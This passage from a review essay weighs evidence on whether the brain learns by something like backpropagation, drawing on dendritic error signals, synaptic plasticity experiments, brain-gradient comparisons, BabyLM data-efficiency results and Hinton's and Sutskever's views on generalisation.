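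The study is good evidence that cortical neurons can receive signals specific to their individual roles in a task. Many neuroscientists had doubted that brains could be this precise.

It does not show that the brain uses backpropagation through many layers. The chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, like the output units of a network. Finding an output unit's error only requires knowing which way the unit affects the result. The harder part of backpropagation is finding the errors of hidden units. For example, if a neuron outside both groups excites a neuron in the second group, backpropagation would signal the outside neuron to become less active, even though it has no direct influence on the screen.

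Some neurons outside the two groups had activity that correlated with one of them, and their dendrites showed the same pattern as that group's. This is suggestive, but correlated neurons need not be connected. Francioni and colleagues say further experiments must test whether errors pass from layer to layer or arise separately in each one.

The signals also differed from the errors in standard backpropagation. If the stripes were 30 degrees from the target, backpropagation would signal the first group to become more active whether the stripes were approaching the target or moving away. The dendritic signals instead depended on whether the error was growing or shrinking. Francioni and colleagues think this could also fit a form of target propagation. They don't yet know where the signals come from or whether they change synapses, since the signals might only affect the neuron's activity at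 that moment.

### Synapses that respond to a change in activity

A signal at the dendrites can drive learning in a neuron only if the neuron's synapses respond in the right way. Under O'Reilly's temporal derivative theory, synapses should strengthen when activity rises and weaken when it falls. Jang, Flores and colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested this in slices of mouse hippocampus (*Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, 2026).

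The experimenters stimulated the incoming nerve fibres at 25 or 50 pulses per second and injected a matching low or high current into the receiving neuron. Each trial lasted 200 milliseconds, and the activity could change halfway through. After ten trials, they waited about half an hour and then measured how strongly the neuron responded to a test pulse.

The theory's rule multiplies the sender's activity by the receiver's activity in each half, then subtracts the first product from the second. If low activity counts as 1 and high activity as 2, a rise from low to high in both neurons gives 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = +3. A simple Hebbian rule adds the two products instead, so it predicts the most strengthening when activity is high throughout.

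| Activity | Temporal derivative rule | Simple Hebbian rule | Measured strength (1 = no change) | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 25 to 50 | +3 | 5 | 1.42 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| Falls from 50 to 25 | −3 | 5 | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 18 |
| Stays at 25 | 0 | 2 | 1.12 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| Stays at 50 | 0 | 8 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 11 |

Rising and falling activity changed the synapses in opposite directions, even though the total stimulation was the same. The difference of 0.69 is convincing, at nearly four times its standard error, and a rule based only on total activity can't explain it. The difference of 0.33 between rising activity and constant high activity is less certain, because it is only about twice its standard error. It would take more cells to show clearly that constant high activity strengthens synapses less than rising activity does.

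The experiment is also far from a full test of the theory. The slices came from the hippocampus of mice 16 to 18 days old, whereas the theory is mainly about the neocortex. The researchers imposed the activity, so there was no prediction, outcome or task. They also always changed the activity of the sender and the receiver together, although a synapse in a real network should be able to learn from a change in the receiver alone. If the sender stayed at 1 while the receiver rose from 1 to 2, the rule predicts that the synapse would change by +1, but they didn't test this case.

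O'Reilly presents the result as direct evidence for the theory's account of how synapses work, but the experiment didn't identify the molecules involved. Jang and colleagues call their findings both "critical empirical support" for backpropagation in the neocortex and "an important first step" in testing it, and the second description seems fairer.

### Looking for gradients in human brain responses

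In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) looked for backpropagation across the whole visual system. They used DINOv3, a vision model that learns without labels by training one network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. For each photograph, they calculated the model's activations (the activity of its units) and the gradients that backpropagation would use to train it.

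They compared these with existing recordings of people looking at the same photographs. Functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, showed where the brain responded in eight people. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields, showed when it responded in four others. They reduced each layer's activations or gradients to 300 numbers per photograph. They then found the weighted sum of these that best predicted the brain's response at a given place or time, and tested it on other photographs.

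The gradients predicted brain responses in both kinds of recording, and the same was true for seven other vision models. But if the brain passed errors backwards in the same way as the model, their places and timing should match too. Each layer's gradients are used to change that layer, so they should appear in the same part of the brain as its activations. They should also start with the last layer and move towards the first. DINOv3's gradients did neither:

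| Signal | Backpropagation implies | Raugel and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, place | Later layers match areas further from the primary visual cortex | This order, with a correlation of 0.35 |
| Gradients, place | The same order | The reverse order, with a correlation of −0.27 |
| Activations, time | Later layers match later responses | This order |
| Gradients, time | Later layers match earlier responses, after the activations | All layers peak together, at the same time as the last layer's activations |

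The correlations between a brain area's distance from the primary visual cortex (V1) and the model layer that predicts it best are both weak. Distance accounts for about 12% of the variation in the best layer for activations and 7% for gradients (the squared correlations). The correlation for gradients is also only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The gradient result is better evidence that the expected order is missing than that the order is truly reversed.

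Gradients' ability to predict brain responses is weak evidence for error signals, because gradients also contain information about the image. In the two-weight chain, for example, the slope for the second weight is the error multiplied by the hidden value. Raugel and colleagues therefore measured how much adding the gradients improved predictions that already used the activations. The predictions improved, mainly in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the photograph appeared. The gradients therefore contain information that a weighted sum of the activations does not, but this information need not be an error. It could be how unusual a photograph is, for instance, which might affect the brain's response for other reasons.

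The missing order is also hard to interpret because nobody was learning the model's task during the recordings. Raugel and colleagues describe them as passive viewing, although the people in the fMRI study had to recognise repeated photographs. A brain that used backpropagation might send few errors while looking at ordinary scenes, or it might be reducing a different loss. Two networks with identical activations can have quite different gradients if their targets differ. For example, with the loss from the first section and an output of 0.7, the slope for the output is −0.3 if the target is 1 and +0.7 if the target is 0.

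The recordings may also be too coarse. In Francioni and colleagues' mice, neurons with opposite signals lay side by side. Between periods of rising and falling error, the average dendritic signal changed by about +0.11 in one group and −0.19 in the other. An average over both groups would have changed by only −0.04. Each point in an fMRI scan combines the activity of very many neurons, so tailored signals could largely cancel out. Raugel and colleagues also reduced the MEG data to 30 measurements per second, which would make it hard to see a backward pass that took less than about 33 milliseconds. That rate was still high enough to show the order of the activations clearly.

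Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and deep networks "likely rely on fundamentally different mechanisms" for learning. Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The results count against a slow wave of DINOv3-like gradients passing back through the visual system each time a person sees a picture. They do not rule out gradients of another loss, errors carried by small changes in activity, or signals confined to dendrites.

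### Do similar representations imply similar learning?

The resemblance between the visual cortex and networks trained by backpropagation would be good evidence that the brain learns in a similar way only if other learning rules led to different activity.

In *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?*, Liu, Yang and Cueva (2025) compared recurrent networks trained with backpropagation through time to networks trained with e-prop. They compared each network's activity with that of recorded neurons using methods such as Procrustes analysis, which rotates and rescales one set of activity patterns to fit the other as closely as possible and then measures the remaining mismatch.

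When the networks were equally accurate, e-prop matched the recordings about as well as backpropagation through time did. The architecture and starting conditions could affect the match more than the learning rule did. We therefore can't tell from the match which of these two rules is closer to the one the brain uses. A good match also doesn't reliably indicate good generalisation, because e-prop networks had the larger generalisation gaps in the earlier experiments by Liu, Ghosh and colleagues. But those experiments used different tasks, so nobody has shown both results in the same networks.

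### The untrained network that seemed to match the brain best

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, April 2026) suggests that early visual areas might not need a learning rule. Leutenegger trained four copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, each with a different rule (backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding or a spike-timing rule), and left a fifth copy untrained. He then compared all five with fMRI responses to 720 photographs in three people.

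The comparison used representational similarity analysis, which measures how much the network's responses to each pair of photographs differ and how much the brain's responses differ. The score is the correlation between these two sets of differences, so it is high when photographs that produce similar responses in the network also produce similar responses in the brain.

In V1, the untrained network scored 0.053, compared with 0.022 after training with backpropagation and 0.009 after training with feedback alignment. But these scores were very low, and a single number for each photograph's brightness scored 0.054. The untrained network's advantage also disappeared when the networks were given photographs at the small size used in training.

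Leutenegger's *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (November 2026) traced the advantage to how the original analysis had prepared the data. Some points in V1 responded more strongly than others to every photograph, and the analysis had not removed this common pattern.

A small example shows why this matters. Suppose three points in the brain respond to photograph A with (1, −2, 1), to photograph B with the opposite pattern, (−1, 2, −1), and to photograph C with the same pattern as A but five times as strongly, (5, −10, 5). The analysis measures the difference between two responses as 1 minus their correlation. Adding a common pattern of (10, 0, −10) to all three responses changes the differences as follows:

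| Pair | Difference without the common pattern | Difference with it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (opposite patterns) | 2 | 0.06 |
| A and C (same pattern, different strength) | 0 | 0.14 |

With the common pattern included, A looks more like its opposite than like a stronger version of itself. The comparison then depends mostly on how strongly each photograph excites the area, which in V1 is closely related to the photograph's contrast. Including the common pattern had the same effect on the networks' responses, and the effect was larger for the untrained network than for the trained one.

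Removing the common pattern reduced the untrained network's advantage from 0.030 to 0.005. Leutenegger also predicted that leaving the pattern in would create a false advantage in a second dataset, and this happened in all eight people. With the standard preparation of that dataset, none of 28 versions of the analysis favoured the untrained network.

The trained network did better in both datasets under a different method, which predicts the response at each point in V1 from the network's activity. But a simple description of each photograph's brightness and contrast predicted V1 responses better than any of the networks. The corrected results therefore give no good reason to think that untrained networks match V1 better than trained ones, and they show that these small trained networks are poor models of V1.

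Leutenegger added a note to the April paper saying that its central result was not robust. Another of its findings is more robust. In the lateral occipital complex, an area that responds to objects, the network trained with backpropagation scored 0.008 and the untrained network scored −0.003, and this advantage remained after one of the main corrections. Training therefore seems to make the network more like this part of the brain.

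The four trained networks did not differ reliably in this area, although their accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 39% for feedback alignment to 75% for backpropagation. This fits the finding that the learning rule may have little effect on similarity to the brain. But the scores were all below 0.018, a rough estimate of what a model would score if it captured everything the three people's responses had in common. With scores this low and only three people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the rules.

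## How human and animal generalisation compares with that of networks

Children learn to speak from far less language than current language models need, but it is hard to say how much of this difference comes from the learning rule, because children and models also differ in architecture, in experience and in what they start with. "Generalises better" can mean making fewer errors on new examples after the same training, or reaching the same accuracy after less training. Comparisons between people and networks mostly use the second meaning.

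### Words heard by children and read by language models

Children hear about 2 to 7 million words a year, according to an estimate by Gilkerson and colleagues cited in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). The cognitive scientist Michael Frank, quoted by Wilkins in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (2026), says that toddlers start producing sentences after 10 to 30 million words, whereas GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produces only nonsense after training on 30 million. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes that current models train on trillions of words.

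| Learner | Words |
|---|---|
| Toddler who is starting to produce sentences | 10–30 million |
| Child of 12, at 2–7 million words a year | 24–84 million |
| Model in the BabyLM Challenge | up to 10 or 100 million |
| Current large language model | trillions |

At 7 million words a year, it would take about 143,000 years to hear a trillion words.

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train the best language model on roughly the amount of language a child hears. For 2026 the organisers kept the training limits of 10 and 100 million words and added Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. On 6 May 2026, the best scores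 on the multilingual leaderboard were 80.75% for English, from about 100 million words, and 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese, from 50 million words each (*Right Tool, Right Job*, 2026).

Models learn much less about the world from this amount of text. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the best English model trained on 100 million words scored 59.54% on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge on which guessing scores 50%.

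The 2025 results also depended on the skill tested. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that some small models matched a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP, a test of grammar. All the small models did worse than people on GLUE, which tests language understanding. They also fell well short of children at noticing when a speaker breaks the norms of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models trained on a realistic amount of data learn a wide range of grammatical constructions, including hard ones. Learning much of grammar therefore doesn't seem to require trillions of words, but understanding and world knowledge are harder to learn from so little text.

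Changing the model can reduce how much data it needs. In the 2025 challenge, GPT-BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words as well as predict the next one, averaged up to 43.5 points across all the tests. GPT-2 averaged 36.2 after training on the same 100 million words, though some other training settings differed. Both models learn by backpropagation, so at least part of the gap between children and standard language models could close without a new learning rule.

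### What the word counts omit

Besides hearing words, children see and handle the things people talk about, choose what to look at, and get answers when they speak. But their task is harder in that speech is a continuous stream of sound, while a text model receives its words already separated. Models entered in the BabyLM challenge could also train on each text about ten times.

Some researchers have tried to give networks more of a child's experience. A team at New York University trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, together with 37,486 utterances (Washington Square News, 2024). The model learned to connect words with objects, especially common ones such as apples and cribs, but had trouble with knives. It used still frames and written transcripts, and PsyPost (2024) points out that it had no equivalent of the child's own actions.

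A project led by Uri Hasson at Princeton used recordings from the homes of eight children during their first thousand days. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) describes the method. Each child had a separate model, which divided the sound into 20-millisecond pieces and learned to predict what came next. It processed the days in order and replayed each day's recordings at the end of that day to imitate sleep. After about one simulated year it could recognise the sounds of English, and it then learned several thousand words at nearly the same rate as the children. The preprint, *The First 1000 Days*, also reports that what a model learned from one child carried over to others.

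This is good evidence that a network can learn words from the amount of speech a child hears, without built-in knowledge of language. It is much weaker evidence about grammar or conversation. However, children learn new words faster as they learn more of them, and *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports that language models do not.

The BabyLM competition results don't yet show that vision explains the remaining gap. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry with images beat the organisers' baseline that year. The organisers later said that the ready-made image features they supplied may have held the models back, so the result is weak evidence of how useful vision is to a child. The simpler speech that children hear also doesn't explain the gap. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed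 Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, compared speech addressed to children with Wikipedia text in three languages and found no consistent advantage for the speech.

The less data a learner has, the more its inductive bias, or preference for some generalisations over others, affects what it learns. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that this bias dominates in a model trained on as much input as a child receives. If the same is true of children, it is important to know where their bias comes from.

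### What animals inherit

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, argued in the 2019 paper *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from the highly structured brains animals are born with, rather than from clever learning algorithms. This structure lets animals do many things right away and learn others very quickly. On this view, comparing a newborn animal with an untrained network is unfair, because evolution has already built in much of what the animal would otherwise have to learn.

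The human genome is far too small to list the connections of a human brain. It has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits. Naming one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10¹⁴ synapses would take roughly 600,000 times as many bits as the genome has. The genome can therefore contain only compact rules for wiring the brain, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so a complete list would fit easily into its genome.

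Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, published in 2024. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a large network on a task in the usual way.
2. Train a much smaller "genomic" network to reproduce its weights. The small network receives labels for two units and returns the weight of the connection between them.
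3. Use the small network to generate the weights of a new large network, and test the new network before it has learned anything.
4. Train the new large network and repeat the process.

If 1,000 units each connect to 1,000 others, there are a million weights. A 10-bit label can identify each unit, so the small network needs 20 inputs for the labels of the two units that a weight connects. With 30 hidden units, it has 661 adjustable numbers, about 1,500 times fewer than the weights it generates.

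Shuvaev and colleagues compressed standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and the new networks' accuracy before training could approach that of fully trained ones. On complex but not simple tasks, the compressed starting point also helped the network learn a different dataset. They suggest that the bottleneck acts as a regulariser by keeping a circuit's general features and losing its details.

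The countable-hypothesis bound helps to explain why inheritance would reduce the need for data. The bound is tighter for functions with shorter descriptions, and evolution can shape the code in which they are described. Suppose a useful function takes 80,000 bits to describe in a general code, but only 8,000 bits given what the animal has inherited. With 50,000 examples, the bound's margin falls from 0.74 to 0.24, whatever learning rule the animal uses.

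The experiment is not a realistic model of evolution, because the small network copies weights that the large one has learned. Animals cannot write what they have learned into their DNA, and natural selection can only favour genomes that happen to build better brains. The results show that a small genome could pass on a useful bias, but not how much of human ability is inherited.

Evolution may also supply goals for learning. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, propose that brain areas reduce many losses, which change as the animal develops. A brain area could first learn to detect faces using a crude inherited rule, such as two dots above a line, and later learn to recognise expressions. With a suitable sequence of goals, a relatively small amount of information might be enough to guide this learning. Zador's argument is therefore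 compatible with gradient-based learning in the brain.

### The direct-fit view

Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein put more weight on experience in their 2020 paper *Direct Fit to Nature*. They argue that brains and artificial networks both have enough adjustable connections to fit a dense sample of the world directly. In their view, both can then handle new cases that lie between familiar ones without discovering the simple rules that generated the data.

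Suppose a learner has seen the squares of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10. It can estimate the square of 5.05 by averaging the squares of 5.0 and 5.1, which gives 25.505. The true value is 25.5025. But if it uses the nearest example to estimate the square of 20, it gets 100 instead of 400. Without learning what squaring is, the learner generalises well within the range of its examples but badly outside it.

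Dense sampling is plausible for vision. A three-year-old who has been awake for ten hours a day has had about 39 million seconds of visual experience. At one view per second, that is about 30 times the number of training images in ImageNet, although successive views are often nearly the same. Dense sampling is less plausible for language, because words combine in so many ways that 30 million words cover only a tiny share of the sentences a child can understand.

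Experiments with networks fit the direct-fit view fairly well. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 88 billion tokens of text filtered to match what American schools teach up to fifth grade. Larger models and further training improved performance on this material but barely helped with more advanced problems. This may not distinguish networks from people, since most ten-year-olds also need lessons to learn algebra. The models were also trained on hundreds of times as much language as a child of that age has heard.

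In Hasson's later project, models trained on only part of a child's recordings learned far fewer words. Hasson's direct-fit theory predicts this, but so does almost any theory of learning. The theory allows for inheritance, because Hasson and colleagues treat evolution as another process that fits organisms to their environment.

### Giving a network a prior

Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths tested whether a better starting point reduces the need for data. Their 2025 paper, *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, starts with a Bayesian model that gives higher probability to languages with certain kinds of structure, such as repetition. They drew many artificial languages from this model and trained a network on a few examples from each. After each language, they adjusted the network's starting weights so that it would learn the next one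 better. The resulting starting weights bias the network towards such structure but leave it as flexible as before.

A learner might see the strings "ab", "abab" and "ababab". Many rules fit these strings, but a learner that expects repetition will accept "abababab" and reject "abba". McCoy and Griffiths found that their network could learn such patterns from few examples, as the Bayesian model could, while the same network with ordinary starting weights could not. Their network could also learn from millions of words of real English, which is impractical for the Bayesian model. On English, its advantage over the network with ordinary starting weights was much smaller, perhaps because the artificial languages capture only a little of what is useful for English.

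This is one of the most informative experiments on the question because both networks learned the new languages by gradient descent, and the large difference in how much data they needed came from their starting weights alone. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) applied a related idea in the BabyLM Challenge by training a model on artificial structural data before training it on any English, Dutch or Chinese.

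### Consistency on easy questions

Current models also make errors that seem strange to people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

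A stricter score is bound to be lower. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row 61% of the time. The same applies to a person who is occasionally careless. The choice of questions also exaggerates the contrast, because Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, but didn't select questions that people tend to get wrong.

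People are not very consistent on some other questions. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people give matching answers to differently worded questions about their values about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models it tested did so every time. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people who saw everyday reasoning questions again after getting them wrong were only moderately consistent. The visual errors are therefore good evidence that models differ from people, but the fall from 97% to 86% is not evidence that people are more consistent overall.

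Some of the models' errors may come from shortcuts in their training data. A different learning rule would not necessarily remove these errors, since relying on the shortcuts also reduces the training loss.

### Learning after training ends

Another difference is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses much of what it learned earlier when it learns something new. People forget too, but they can keep learning for decades without losing most of what they know. Test accuracy doesn't measure this difference because researchers normally test a network with its weights fixed. Two networks that both score 90% on a test could score 89% and 40% on it after learning a new subject. *The brain as a blueprint* describes the difficulty of accumulating knowledge step by step as a general weakness of standard deep learning.

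A language model can use new information in its current text without changing its weights, but it loses that information when the text is gone. Replay is one way to make learning more lasting. In the Princeton project, models trained without nightly replay of the day's recordings had trouble learning words even when the recordings contained plenty of speech. The timing of a learner's experience can therefore matter as well as how its weights change.

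### Hinton's and Sutskever's judgements

Geoffrey Hinton, who had criticised backpropagation in 2017, suggested in an interview with *MIT Technology Review* in May 2023 that it might be a much better learning algorithm than the brain's. He thought that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person, even though the largest language models then had at most about a trillion connections and the human brain has about 100 trillion.

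GPT-4 shows that backpropagation can store a great deal of knowledge in relatively few connections. But GPT-4 was trained on far more text than any person could read, and much of the brain is used for seeing, moving and keeping the body alive. Comparing GPT-4 with the brain therefore can't separate the effect of the learning algorithm from the effects of the data and the task.

Hinton also rejected the idea that people learn much faster than networks. He argued that the fair comparison is with a trained language model, which can pick up a new task from a few examples, because adults also bring years of experience to such a task. This is a reasonable point about adults, but it doesn't explain how children learn so much from so little language. Charpentier and colleagues could not test their small models this way because models trained on so little data did not reliably develop the ability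 to learn from examples in a prompt. They cite evidence that the mechanism needed for this ability appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the opposite judgement in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, saying that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. He also compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at it, but has less general ability than a talented student who practises for 100.

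The word counts support Sutskever if "generalise" means learning from little data. They don't show that fully trained models do worse on new examples from the same source as their training data. Current models can go well beyond textbook exercises. Kelly and colleagues mention that models contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow.

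Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and moving. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, so he suspects that people also have a better way of learning. This is the strongest argument that the learning rule matters, but it is not conclusive. A student of programming already knows a language and has years of practice at reasoning, and inherited abilities that evolved for other purposes may also help. In addition, McCoy and Griffiths's network learned faster without a better learning rule.

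The two judgements can be reconciled because brains and language models face opposite problems. A person has about 100,000 synapses for every second of life, by Hinton's figures, whereas efficiently trained language models have about one weight for every 20 tokens. Backpropagation may be better at fitting a huge amount of text into a limited number of weights, and the brain better at using a huge number of connections to learn from limited experience.

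To test whether the learning rule causes this difference, researchers would have to train the same large network with a brain-like rule and measure how much data it needs. The small-scale comparisons with limited data gave mixed results, and no one has been able to make the comparison at the scale of language models because brain-like rules do not yet work well enough at that scale.
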